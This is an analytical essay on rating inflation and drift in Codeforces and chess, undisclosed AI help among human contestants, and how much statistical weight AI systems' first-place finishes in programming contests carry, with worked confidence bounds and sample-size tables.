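A rated round mostly moves points from some competitors to others, so the total changes mainly when people arrive or leave. Suppose a newcomer starts at 1500 but is really at the 1000 level, loses 500 points over several rounds and quits. Other competitors keep those 500 points. If 1,000 newcomers do this and 20,000 competitors remain, those who remain gain an average of 25 points each without getting any better.

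People who improve have the opposite effect. Someone who starts at 1500, trains for years and leaves at 2500 takes 1,000 points out of the pool, which lowers the ratings of rivals whose skill never changed. If everyone improves at the same pace, ratings stay the same, but each one represents more skill than before.

In chess, too, the same rating may not mean the same skill in different years. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, uses himself as an example in notes for the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). He took points out of the rating pool by leaving with more than he brought. He also suggests that points may spread too slowly through the pool, and that outside events can separate ratings from skill. During the pandemic, young players kept improving online, but the international chess federation, FIDE, rates only games played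 in person, so their ratings were too low when they returned.

A better statistical model doesn't necessarily make ratings comparable across years. Elo-MMR, the rating system that Ebtekar and Liu built, assumes that a person's skill is as likely to fall as to rise between rounds, and it too would miss an improvement shared by everyone. In Ebtekar and Liu's test, the higher-rated of two competitors placed at least as high as the other 78.6% of the time under Elo-MMR and 78.3% under the Codeforces formula, which they describe as "curbing rampant inflation". Adding 100 points to everyone's rating would change neither percentage, so this test can't detect drift.

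### What Codeforces changed

Codeforces published its rating formula in October 2015. In *Open Codeforces Rating System*, MikeMirzayanov (2015) described rating inflation as the rich getting richer. The original correction kept the total rating of a group of top competitors constant. If that group had gained an average of 30 points in a round, everyone in the round lost 30.

After Round 327, later that month, Codeforces limited this correction to about 10 points. It also added the step that makes all the changes in a round add up to slightly less than zero, a loss of about one point per competitor. If 20,000 people each enter 25 rounds, they lose 500,000 points in total, the same number that the 1,000 newcomers in the example left behind. But the deduction doesn't depend on how many newcomers arrive or how weak they are, so it would match the points they leave behind only by luck.

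Monthly counts of active competitors suggest that the new formula shifted the middle of the scale. On 1 October 2015, 29.9% of active competitors were rated at least 1600. Three months later only 24.9% were, although the number of active competitors had barely changed, from 23,223 to 24,013. The number rated at least 3000 rose from two to four over the same period. A rating of 1600 had probably become harder to reach while the top of the scale had not, but the counts alone can't prove that the formula was responsible.

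In the next major change, MikeMirzayanov lowered newcomers' starting rating from 1500 to 1400 so that they would add fewer points to the pool. *Why did Codeforces change the initial rating from 1500 to 0?* dates this change to May 2020. In the earlier example, each newcomer would now leave behind 400 points instead of 500, and each remaining competitor would gain 20 points instead of 25.

Codeforces starts a new account at 1400 in its calculations but displays the rating as 0. It then adds 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50 points to the displayed rating over the first six rounds, on top of the changes earned in contests. Someone who performs exactly at the 1400 level is therefore shown as 500 after one round and 850 after two. This doesn't change what an established rating means, but the extra low ratings on the list can raise its percentile.

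Some users thought ratings deflated in 2020. *Rating deflation in 2020 Div. 2* cites a competitor with 777 rounds whose rating fell by about 150 points that year. The pool was changing quickly, with the number of active competitors growing by 43% between January and August. But weak newcomers should push other people's ratings up, so growth would cause deflation only if many newcomers were better than their starting rating or improved quickly. One person's decline could also have personal causes.

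### Have top ratings inflated?

The number of people with very high ratings has grown much faster than the pool:

| | 1 January 2015 | 1 August 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active competitors | 21,827 | 98,330 |
| Rated at least 1600 | 31% | 17% |
| Rated at least 2400 | 0.57% | 0.55% |
| Rated at least 2600 | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| Rated at least 3000 | 0.009% (2 people) | 0.038% (37 people) |

The user pani.natalia found a similar pattern from 2018 to 2021. The share of active users with a grandmaster rating stayed between 0.65% and 0.69%, while the share of those grandmasters who were legendary grandmasters rose from 6.6% to 8.5%. Someone answering a question from the user meme had already concluded that there was no serious inflation "except at the very highest level".

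A steady share of grandmasters doesn't prove that a rating still means the same skill. If most of the 76,000 additional competitors were beginners, the share rated above 2400 should have fallen. It may have stayed steady because the strong competitors of 2015 kept training and new talent arrived, or because 2400 became easier to reach. The same two explanations could also account for the growth above 3000.

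Record ratings don't settle the question either. Korotkevich set the previous record of 3979 on 22 January 2022, according to tryharderforioi100. On 30 August 2024, MikeMirzayanov (2024) announced in *Congratulations* that Korotkevich had passed 4000. His new rating of 4009 was only 30 points above a record more than two and a half years old, a difference well within the noise of one person's rating. In January 2025, warmingcium (2025) reported in *Congratulations* that jiangly had become the second person to reach 4000.

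By spring 2026 nobody was above 4000, but this doesn't look like general deflation. The ten highest ratings averaged 3572 in a list from January 2025 and 3526 in Codeforces' list from spring 2026. Of the three people in both top tens, Jiangly lost 394 points, Korotkevich lost 345, and Benq gained 309. A shift of the whole scale would have moved all three in the same direction, so it can't be the main reason for Korotkevich's fall.

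### The same problem, eight years later

Problems offer a more direct test because their text doesn't change. 123gjweq2 (2024) noticed in *Are people really that much better nowadays?* that Codeforces had used the same problem twice, about eight years apart. Codeforces rates the older version, 733E, at 2400 and the newer one, 1936B, at 2000.

Taken literally, this means that someone rated 2000 had a one in eleven chance of solving the problem the first time and an even chance the second. A rating of 2000 would then represent 400 points more skill than before, which is deflation of about 50 points a year, although the counts of top ratings had seemed to suggest inflation.

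The 400 points probably exaggerate the drift. The problem was fifth in its first contest and second in the later one, so people may have had more time for it the second time. Some may have remembered it, and its main idea may have become a standard technique. Someone replied to 123gjweq2 that people get better when knowledge is more freely available. That would be a real improvement, but perhaps only on problems of this type. People are also more likely to post about a repeated problem if its two ratings are far apart. A proper test would need many repeated problems, chosen without looking at their ratings.

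The evidence doesn't establish whether the same rating has come to represent more or less skill over the past decade. Such drift alone could easily explain a 100-point difference between ratings from years far apart.

### When contestants use AI

Another problem since 2024 is that some of the rated humans may be getting help from AI. MikeMirzayanov (2024) announced limits on AI use in *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* on 14 September, just after OpenAI released o1. The Decoder reported that o1 had reached a rating of 1807 in simulated contests, above 93% of competitors.

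By December, the rule allowed contestants to use AI to translate a problem or complete routine code. They could not give it any part of a problem to get a solution, or ask it to fix a rejected program. To detect cheating, Codeforces looked for matching programs whose shared code hadn't been public before the round. But an AI system can write a different program for each contestant. In *A Concern Regarding AI*, chenhongrui (2025) pointed out that someone who takes only the idea from AI and writes the code themselves might never get caught. MikeMirzayanov acknowledged that an online contest can't enforce all its rules strictly.

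AtCoder first restricted AI in its easier algorithm contests. It extended the ban to its hardest ones in October 2025, according to AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement*. Its heuristic contests had prohibited only automating the improvement of a solution. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* announces a change for the shorter ones because AI can now do much of the work at a high level. Some human ratings in those contests therefore reflect AI help that the rules allowed.

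Most of the evidence about cheating on Codeforces comes from users' posts. *Mass cheating using AI* (soullless, 2025) compared the standings of one unusual round in March 2025 with those of 100 earlier contests and estimated, without counting cheaters, that their number had grown at least tenfold.

ink65536 (2026), in *Goodbye 2025*, gives a firmer number. The author moved from 3141st to 3017th place when Codeforces removed 124 people ranked higher, about 4% of them. The post blames AI for all 124 cases, but some may have involved ordinary copying. One of the replies to ink65536 objected to the title's claim about "top ranks", since the figures concern the top 3,000 as a whole. On the other hand, the 124 include only the people Codeforces caught.

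By March 2026, suspicion of cheating extended to the top 10 finishers in Division 1 rounds. In *I guess cheaters are now affecting the top 10 of div 1s*, 123gjweq2 (2026) also noted that an account called ChatGPT4.0 had solved every problem in a Division 1 round and finished first unofficially. The account seemed to exist for testing AI models. Undisclosed AI accounts are harder to leave out of a comparison with humans than openly labelled ones like this.

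Logs from security contests show a similar change. CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut* found that participants began solving challenges faster in 2023, and novices began succeeding in categories where they rarely had before. Both trends grew through 2025 and 2026. According to the paper, AI help is the most plausible main cause. This makes widespread AI use on Codeforces more believable, but doesn't measure how common it is there.

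### How far could cheating move the ratings?

For someone in the middle of the standings, one round has little effect. In the made-up Division 2 field from the previous section, moving from 3141st to 3017th place raises the performance rating by about 17 points and the official rating by about 4.

A few cheaters matter much more near the top. Suppose an AI model's score would have earned 10th place in that field, but 20 contestants with undisclosed AI help finish ahead of it. The model places 30th instead, and its performance rating falls from about 2850 to 2640 because the calculation counts those 20 people as ordinary competitors who all had an exceptional day.

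Cheaters also take points from everyone else. An account that starts at 1400 and climbs to 2400 takes 1,000 points from other competitors. If 1,000 accounts do this and the loss falls on 50,000 people, each loses 20 points on average, and those who often compete against cheaters lose more. An honest competitor's rating then reflects more skill than the same rating used to, so a model rated against honest competitors gets a lower rating for the same performance.

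Cheating can also make AI models look better than they are. If some of the accounts near the top are really AI, a system that beats them hasn't necessarily beaten the people named on the list. Even if Codeforces later removes those accounts, the ratings of the humans who competed against them may still be too low.

Problem ratings are even more sensitive to AI help. Suppose 1,000 people rated 1700 attempt a problem whose correct rating is 2500. Without help, about ten would solve it. If another 40 get the solution from AI, the total rises to about 50, which implies a rating of only about 2210. The real effect would usually be smaller, because stronger competitors' results count too.

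This could also explain why models got lower ratings on recent rounds in Zheng and colleagues' tests. If AI help made the problems look easier than they were, models would have earned less credit for solving them. Organisers may also have chosen problems that are hard for models, and the fitted ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Comparing within the same contests

The simplest protection against drift is to compare a model with the people who took the same contests. If it placed 20th in a 2026 round, it did better than all but 19 of the entrants, whatever their ratings would have meant in 2016. It is also safe to compare two models that attempted the same contests. Neither comparison shows whether a model would have beaten Korotkevich at his 2022 level.

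Undisclosed AI help is harder to avoid. Rounds from before 2023 have almost none, but today's models may have seen their problems in training. New rounds avoid this, but their human results are less trustworthy. The 12 contests OpenAI used to test o3 ended in August 2024, just before o1 came out, so they were a fairly good compromise for a model of that time. That compromise isn't available for a model whose training data extends into 2026.

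### A frozen model as a fixed marker

Another way to measure drift is to keep one competitor unchanged and see whether its rating moves. One example is Maia, a set of chess programs that imitate humans at different levels. A post on the chess site Lichess, *why is there rating deflation on lichess*, reports that three Maia bots each lost more than 100 points in three years. If the programs stayed the same, opponents with a given rating had probably become stronger. But people may also have learned how to beat these bots.

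A developer could do the same with an older programming model by running it on each year's new rounds with the same settings. The model should have downloadable weights, because a company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts.

Detecting a drift of 100 points in the rating scale would take a lot of data. Suppose the model's performance rating has a standard deviation of 350 points between contests. We would want the difference between its average ratings in two periods to have a standard error of no more than 50. That takes 98 contests in each period, or nearly two years of weekly rounds, and by then the scale may have moved again.

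A frozen model's rating could also fall because organisers choose problems of a kind it is bad at solving. Using several frozen models with different strengths would help, since a shift in the rating scale should affect them all about equally. Even a reliable frozen model would mainly measure drift near its own rating. A model rated 2000 can't show whether a rating of 3500 still means the same skill, because it would solve almost none of the problems that determine ratings at that level.

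### Judging the work itself

Chess skill can be measured without relying on opponents' ratings. Regan uses a chess program far stronger than any human to examine each move. He counts how often a player chooses the move the program ranks first and measures how much worse the player's other moves are. If players rated 2000 choose worse moves than players rated 2000 did in earlier years, ratings have inflated, even if they still win as often against one another.

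Regan expects these measures to follow a straight line when plotted against ratings, but in games from 2010 to 2019 the rate of matching moves followed a curve. FIDE's statistician, Jeff Sonas, separately found that ratings had become less accurate at predicting results, mainly below 2000. Among other changes, he proposed that FIDE raise the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400 and change how newcomers get their first ratings. In March 2024, FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so 1500 became 1700 and 1900 became 1940.

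The University at Buffalo notes show a nearly perfect straight line for matching moves in games from the second half of that year. The measure of lost value still curved below 1800, though Regan thinks his scaling formula might be the cause. So even in chess, whether the scale looks right can depend on how moves are judged.

A chess program can evaluate every move a player makes, but programming contests have no equivalent. Their tests show whether a program works, but not how difficult it was to find the idea behind it. The closest substitute is to give old contests to many of today's strong competitors, as one reply to pani.natalia suggested. Another reply objected that many once-difficult problems are now too well known, and a strong competitor may already have solved them in practice.

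The Codeforces user _ahat proposed setting each problem's difficulty before the contest instead. Trusted testers would solve and rate the problems, and a contestant's performance would depend only on which ones they solved and how quickly. A cheater could still get a high rating but wouldn't take points from anyone else. The testers would need to keep the same standard for years while their own skills changed. For the hardest problems, Codeforces would have to find testers among the few people rated near 3500, who might prefer to compete.

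## What do first-place finishes by AI systems add?

When an AI system takes the same contest as the best humans at the same time, the standings show directly who did better. Nobody has to convert the result into a rating, so the comparison doesn't depend on rating drift or on how well the Elo formula handles large gaps. The problems are also too new to be in the system's training data.

A direct result still involves luck, and it covers only the people who entered. The conditions can also differ between people and machines in ways that the standings don't show. These are the main cases from 2025 and 2026:

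| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result | Human field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | OpenAI | 1.65 trillion points (2nd) | 1.81 trillion points | 12 finalists |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 problems | 139 university teams |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 1st | 2nd | 804 people |
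| Codeforces Rounds 1087, 1088 and 1089, March 2026 | GrandCode | 1st in all three | 2nd | Open entry, mostly Division 2 |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | 2nd | Invited finalists |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points | 12 finalists |
| IOI, August 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 points | Nearly 400 school students |

### The student contests

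At the ICPC World Finals, teams of three students share one computer for five hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) relays OpenAI's statement that its system received the same problem PDF and had the same five hours as the students, and that an official judge evaluated its submissions alongside theirs. The system could run code but had no internet access, according to Willison (2025). GPT-5 solved eleven of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last and hardest one after nine submissions.

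The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven problems, according to *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. Google's system competed remotely in the same contest, starting ten minutes after the students. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the system solved ten problems in a combined 677 minutes, which would have placed it second among the university teams.

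OpenAI's system outscored every team at the ICPC, but by only one problem. Working together makes three people harder to beat than they would be separately, although sharing a computer slows them down. The ICPC admits only university students, so the field wasn't the strongest possible.

The IOI is limited to school students. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system placed sixth in 2025, behind five of the 330 human contestants. A year later, an Nvidia system outscored every human contestant. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe the run in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* and believe it is the first time an AI system has outscored the top human on an IOI problem set. The top human was Xu Qiwen of China, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

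Nvidia's system worked during the official contest, before the problems were public. It kept to the contestants' limits of two five-hour sessions, no internet access and 50 submissions per problem, but it wasn't an official entrant and the IOI didn't supervise the run. The system used up to 760 GPUs at once and wrote about 1,800 candidate programs per problem. It submitted ten of these in each of five rounds, using their scores to guide the next round. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the system and the contestants didn't have equal resources.

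### AtCoder's heuristic contests

In a heuristic contest, competitors keep improving a program to raise its score. In AtCoder's 2025 final, they had to guide robots across a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible (홍, 2026, *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*). Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, won by simplifying the task. He moved the robots as one group along a fixed route, adjusted the walls to improve the result, and then guided any remaining robots to their destinations one by one.

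OpenAI's model worked on the same task as the human finalists for ten hours, under the same rules and without human help, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the contest and finished second to Psyho, ahead of the other 11 finalists. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) puts his margin at about 9.5%. Psyho cautioned that a single contest couldn't settle the matter.

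In December 2025, ALE-Agent, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, won a regular four-hour AtCoder contest open to everyone. Sakana AI had AtCoder's permission to enter. The agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then immediately took first place. It briefly fell behind the eventual runner-up, yosupo, but regained the lead about two and a half hours into the contest. It made 4,773 calls to models from OpenAI and Google, and the attempt cost about $1,300.

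This was ALE-Agent's first win after several entries. Its results up to then gave it an estimated rating of 2592, which ranked 66th among active users. A system can evidently win a contest without being the best competitor. The rating may understate the latest version's ability because it includes earlier results, but one win isn't enough to tell by how much.

Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, noted that the agent had done especially well in short ones. The 2026 final tested endurance more, with a single problem over two days. AtCoder chose a problem meant to suit humans, and OpenAI's system still won easily. Psyho told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

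### The 2026 algorithm final

The next day, OpenAI's system faced 12 of the world's best algorithm competitors in a seven-hour contest. It had no internet access. It consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that let the model use more computing power. The system solved three of the five problems quickly and spent hours on the other two, solving D after about three hours and eventually E.

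AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists the value of each problem, which lets us work out what the best human did:

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | Solved | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved | – |
| D | 2,500 | Solved | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved | – |
| Total | | 8,300 | 4,300 |

No human solved C or E, although the machine solved C easily. Reaching 4,300 without those two problems requires solving A, B and D, so a human did solve one of the two problems that held up the machine.

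This contest is the best evidence among the cases here that an AI system can beat elite humans at algorithm problems. AtCoder invited the system, and both sides had the same seven hours. The system's speed didn't inflate its score, because time only breaks ties in this contest. The finalists also had a strong incentive to try, since anyone who finished first and beat the AI would have received an extra 600,000 yen. However, AtCoder's published rules don't limit the system's computing power.

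### GrandCode's three Codeforces wins

GrandCode's entries were very different. Li and colleagues used three accounts with ordinary-looking names, one in each round:

| Round | Division | Account | Time to solve everything | Length of round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1087 | 2 | averyjones1 | 51 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 1088 | 1 and 2 combined | yokeko | 101 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 1089 | 2 | Vortex1 | 57 minutes | 135 minutes |

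GrandCode has two reported scores for each round. The "separate" score is based on when each solution was ready. The "joint" score comes from a single account that waited before submitting the full set. In Round 1088, waiting reduced the score from 16,511 to 15,008, which was still enough for first place.

Li and colleagues say they waited until the human contestants had nearly finished. They mention this just after noting that Codeforces removes accounts it suspects of using AI and watches highly ranked ones more closely. They don't mention an exemption from the site's ban on AI-generated solutions. No independent observer supervised the entries, so readers have to take the developers' word that no person helped.

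Submitting the solutions separately could also have spared the joint account some penalties, because a program that had failed elsewhere could be corrected before the joint account submitted it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may omit some penalties, but consider the effect small because no problem took more than four attempts. The penalty for three failed attempts would usually be 150 points, about 1% of a score of 15,008.

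The larger uncertainty is which humans GrandCode beat. Li and colleagues don't name the legendary grandmasters in the text, and these players had little reason to enter the two Division 2 rounds. They could compete for rating in Round 1088, but the best of them may not have entered. In a similar round the following month, probably no more than three of the world's top ten took part. The names in Round 1088's final standings would settle this, and they matter more than the number of entrants, because most of the thousands who enter such a round have almost no chance of winning.

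Codeforces doesn't appear to have responded publicly to GrandCode, though its users were complaining about AI accounts in general. A commenter on a post by DNR in April 2026 guessed that more than a fifth of the top 100 in Division 1 rounds were cheating, even after Codeforces had removed some offenders. After a round in September 2025, SirOcylder complained that a flood of AI solutions to one problem had pushed honest competitors down, and later added that Codeforces had reversed the rating changes.

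Hidden AI accounts weaken the evidence from first-place finishes less than the evidence from ratings. A system that finishes first has beaten every human who competed honestly, regardless of how many other accounts were run by AI.

### Newer results

The ICPC has not yet held its 2026 World Finals. ICPCNews announced them for 15–20 November 2026 in Dubai, but the ICPC now gives the dates as 4–9 April 2027.

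A less formal comparison used a Codeforces Division 1 round held on 21 November 2026. Five days later, 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) gave three AI models E2, the hardest problem anyone had solved in the round. Of the 519 contestants, only the winner, Kevin114514, had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in about 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in about 15.5. Claude Opus 5.5 returned only a command to test its hypothesis, and it couldn't run the command because its tools were switched off.

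Kevin114514 solved E2 almost 110 minutes into the round, but the gap between 12.5 and 110 minutes exaggerates the difference in speed. He had six other problems to work on and spent only about 40 minutes on E2 after finishing its easier version. The testers also checked the programs on their own computer instead of submitting them to Codeforces. Both programs matched a slow but reliable one on small cases, and they agreed with each other on six large cases. This is good evidence that current models can solve some problems that nearly every elite human fails to solve in a contest. We can't infer who would have won the round, because the testers chose the problem after seeing the results.

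### How much does a run of wins prove?

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of winning each contest, and the contests are independent. Its chance of winning *k* out of *k* is pᵏ. The smaller *p* is, the more surprising a perfect record becomes. For 95% confidence, we rule out any *p* that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that remains satisfies

pᵏ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/k)

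| Wins in a row | 95% lower bound on the chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

The bound after one win is low because the win alone can't rule out a 5% chance of winning. Even a system that wins only one contest in twenty will sometimes win the one we happen to see. But 5% isn't the best estimate of the system's ability.

At 95% confidence, a system needs five straight wins to show that it has a better than even chance of finishing first. GrandCode's three wins put the lower bound on its chance at 37%, if it entered no other rounds. That bound is for a similar mix of rounds, and two of the three were in Division 2. Only Round 1088 combined the two divisions, and one win gives a lower bound of 5%. Three wins are too few to establish the claim by Li and colleagues that GrandCode is the first system that "consistently beats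 all human participants".

The contests also have to be independent, and they may not be if they test the same strengths. A system that is excellent at number theory and poor at geometry could win three contests that contain no geometry, then lose a fourth that does. Three such wins are weaker evidence of its general chances of winning than the table suggests.

### Why not add up all the AI wins?

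The table at the start of this section contains eight first places, if we count GrandCode's rounds separately and treat the best ICPC and IOI scores as wins. These eight wins alone give a lower bound of 69%. OpenAI's second place in 2025 also belongs in the record, which makes it eight wins out of nine and lowers the bound to 57%. If we also include Google's ICPC result and OpenAI's IOI result from 2025, the record is eight out of eleven and the bound is 44%.

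None of these percentages describes a real competitor, because no single system achieved the combined record. If five different systems each entered one contest, four with a 90% chance of winning and one with a 10% chance, all five would win about 7% of the time. So five wins can't rule out that one of the systems is weak, and they don't show which one.

Even one company's results may not be evidence about the same system. OpenAI used different systems in 2025 and 2026, and Borys Minaiev, who works on its reasoning models, said that six months before the 2026 algorithm final they couldn't have solved most of its problems. Psyho's victory in 2025 and OpenAI's ICPC score from that year therefore provide little evidence about the 2026 system.

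The contests also measure different abilities. A system could be far better at solving an exact algorithm problem than at spending two days improving an approximate solution, or the reverse.

The combined results show that several developers, using different methods, have built systems that can finish ahead of strong human fields. This makes it less likely that one company's mistake or unusual test explains the whole pattern. But the results are evidence about AI systems as a group, and estimating how often a particular system would win still requires that system's own record.

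### Losses that nobody reports

The bound also assumes that we know about every contest the system entered. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of winning each contest and secretly enters ten. It has a 62% chance of winning at least three. If it wins three and its developer announces only those, readers will calculate a lower bound of 37%, which is above the true chance. With all ten results, the bound would be 9%.

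GrandCode won three consecutive numbered rounds, which offers some protection against picking out isolated wins. But a developer can also choose when the run starts. A system with an even chance of winning each round has a 12.5% chance of winning three in a row if it enters only three rounds, but a 51% chance of doing so at some point if it enters ten. Li and colleagues don't say whether GrandCode had entered earlier rounds, and this is hard for anyone else to check because it used a new account each time.

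The same problem can arise without anybody hiding a result. If ten developers each enter a different contest with a 10% chance of winning, at least one of them will win 65% of the time. Reporters single out the winner, as they do with record ratings, so the win is weaker evidence than it looks.

The ICPC finals took place on 4 September 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google disclosed their results on 17 September. That delay is reasonable for checking a result, but a company that waits until it knows its score can decide not to announce a bad one. The Decoder expected OpenAI to attempt the IOI in August 2026. Unless a company announces its entry in advance, its silence afterwards could mean either that it didn't enter or that it did poorly.

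AtCoder's finals largely avoided selective reporting, because AtCoder announced the matches against OpenAI on its own contest pages. A loss by OpenAI's system in 2026 would have been public, as its loss in 2025 was. ALE-Agent's record is also easy to check, since it has used one named account and Sakana AI published the agent's earlier results along with its win. We know from those results that a contest winner ranked 66th by rating.

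### What the margin adds

The margin of a win can show how easily the result might have gone the other way, which first place alone does not. In the 2026 algorithm final, OpenAI's system could have failed any one of the five problems and still won. If it had failed either D or E, it would have had 5,800 points, well above the next-highest score of 4,300. It would have lost only if it had failed both, with 3,300 points. At the ICPC, failing one problem would have left OpenAI's system level with the best team at 11 problems solved, and penalty time would have decided first place.

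Problems that no human solved are informative in a similar way. Suppose OpenAI's system and the 12 finalists were all equally good. The system's chance of finishing first would have been 1/13, or about 8%. It was also the only competitor to solve problems C and E. For a problem that only one competitor solved, the chance that the system was the one to solve it is again 1/13. If the two problems are independent, the chance for both is 1/169, or about 0.6%. These two solutions are therefore much stronger evidence against equal ability than the win alone.

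The 0.6% is somewhat too low because problems in one contest aren't fully independent. A competitor having an exceptional day is more likely to solve both. The figure is also based on a striking feature of the result that was picked out afterwards. Even if the real figure were several times larger, it would still be stronger evidence than the 8%.

Humans may still be able to solve a problem that none of them solved during the contest. The runner-up earned 2,500 points for D and may have had no time left for C. With seven more hours, some of the finalists might well have solved C or E. The result shows that the machine could do more than the finalists in seven hours, which is what the contest was designed to measure.

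Heuristic scores are harder to interpret, because a lead of 9.5% could be large on one problem and small on another. It would help to know how far apart the other finalists were. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the final ranking uses more test inputs than the provisional ranking and shares none with it, so a program can't win just because it suits the inputs that competitors saw scored during the contest. But the contest has only one problem, so the ranking doesn't show how the competitors would have done on a different one. Psyho's estimate of a few more days is easier to understand than a percentage, because it expresses the lead as human working time.

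The IOI results are a rare measure of how much a machine's score varies. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran a more general version of their procedure five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0, which is below Xu's 498.27, to 545.8. We can estimate a standard deviation of roughly 22 points from that range. If the scores follow a bell curve, the general version would beat Xu's score in about 86% of runs. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, but we can learn much more from them than from the 5% bound that a single win gives.

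The 86% applies only to these six problems and to the score Xu happened to get. Xu said afterwards that the first day had not gone well, and a second attempt might have produced a higher score. Nvidia can rerun its system on the same problems any number of times, but Xu would remember them on a second attempt.

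## How many contests, and under what conditions, would be enough?

The number of contests needed to show that a machine is better than the best human depends mainly on how far ahead the machine really is.

Suppose a system and a human enter the same *n* contests, and we subtract the human's performance rating from the system's in each one. Let *d* be the system's true lead and *s* the standard deviation of the difference across contests.

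1. The average difference has a standard error of s/√n.
2. We conclude that the system is better only if the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. A system that is merely as good as the human then passes 5% of the time.
3. A system that really is better should usually pass. For an 80% chance of passing, called the test's power, its true lead must be another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold.
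4. So d = (1.645 + 0.842) × s/√n, which gives

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / d)²

If each side's performances have a standard deviation of 300 points, *s* is √(300² + 300²), or 424. The Elo formula gives a 91% chance of placing higher with a 400-point lead, which implies a smaller *s* of about 300. The table shows both values.

| True lead | Contests, s = 424 | Time at 19 contests a year | Contests, s = 300 | Time at 19 contests a year |
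| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 446 | 23 years | 223 | 12 years |
| 100 | 112 | 6 years | 56 | 3 years |
| 200 | 28 | 18 months | 14 | 9 months |
| 300 | 13 | 8 months | 7 | 4 months |
| 500 | 5 | 3 months | 3 | 2 months |

The smallest numbers should be one or two higher, because the tester has to estimate *s* from those few contests. The tester must also decide beforehand what a first place counts as.

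The rate of 19 a year comes from the rounds on which Nvidia tested its models. Those rounds included 11 from January to July 2025 that were either Division 1 or combined Divisions 1 and 2. Codeforces holds many more rounds in total, and Zheng and Dong collected 79 from February to September 2025, but most are too easy to attract the best competitors.

The wait would be longer in practice, because the top-rated person has to enter the contests too. If they enter a third of the elite rounds, 13 shared contests would take about two years. AI systems change much faster than that. Minaiev said OpenAI's models couldn't have solved most of the 2026 algorithm final six months before it was held. By the end of a six-year test, nobody would still be using the AI system being tested, and the human's skill would have changed.

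The human's official rating is only as precise as an average of seven rounds, which limits any test that compares it with the system's average instead of using shared contests. With a standard deviation of 300 points per round, the rating's standard error is 113 points, however many contests the system takes. The smallest lead such a test could detect with 80% power is about 280 points.

### Getting more from each contest

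Shared contests help most when the same problems suit both competitors. If ρ is the correlation between their performances,

s² = (system's spread)² + (human's spread)² − 2ρ × system's spread × human's spread

With spreads of 300, a correlation of 0.5 lowers *s* from 424 to 300, so detecting a 100-point lead takes 56 contests instead of 112. Comparing Nvidia's two models round by round helped even more, as much as tripling the number of rounds would have.

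A human and a machine may have less in common than two models from one company. A performance rating already adjusts for a contest's difficulty, since all contestants faced the same problems, so the two sets of ratings will be positively correlated only if the human and the machine share strengths and weaknesses. If problems that suit one tend to be hard for the other, the correlation is negative. At a correlation of −0.2, the number of contests needed rises from 112 to 134.

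The same method works for ordinary AI benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, and calculates that detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions if their scores have a correlation of 0.5. The calculation mistakenly reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/9. A correlation of 0.5 halves it to 1/12, so about 727 questions would be enough.

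Miller also includes repeated runs in the sample-size formula. If 200 of the system's 300 points of spread come from its own randomness, averaging ten runs in each contest reduces the number of contests needed from 112 to 90. Running it more than ten times hardly helps, because most of the remaining variation comes from the human, who gets only one attempt.

Recording the difference in performance ratings, rather than only who placed higher, reduces the number of contests the test needs. When *s* is 424, a system with a 100-point lead would place higher in about 59% of contests, and a test that recorded only placement would need about 176 contests instead of 112.

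### How other games settled the question

People have argued about whether machines had overtaken them in several games, and the famous matches varied enormously as evidence.

| Game | Result | Chance that an equally good player would do at least as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, 1997 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ | 39%, if half of games are draws |
| Go, 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 19% |
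| Go, 2016–17 | AlphaGo Master beat professionals 60–0 | About 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Poker, 2017 | Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands | About 0.02% |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar rated above 99.8% of ranked players | Not a test against the best player |

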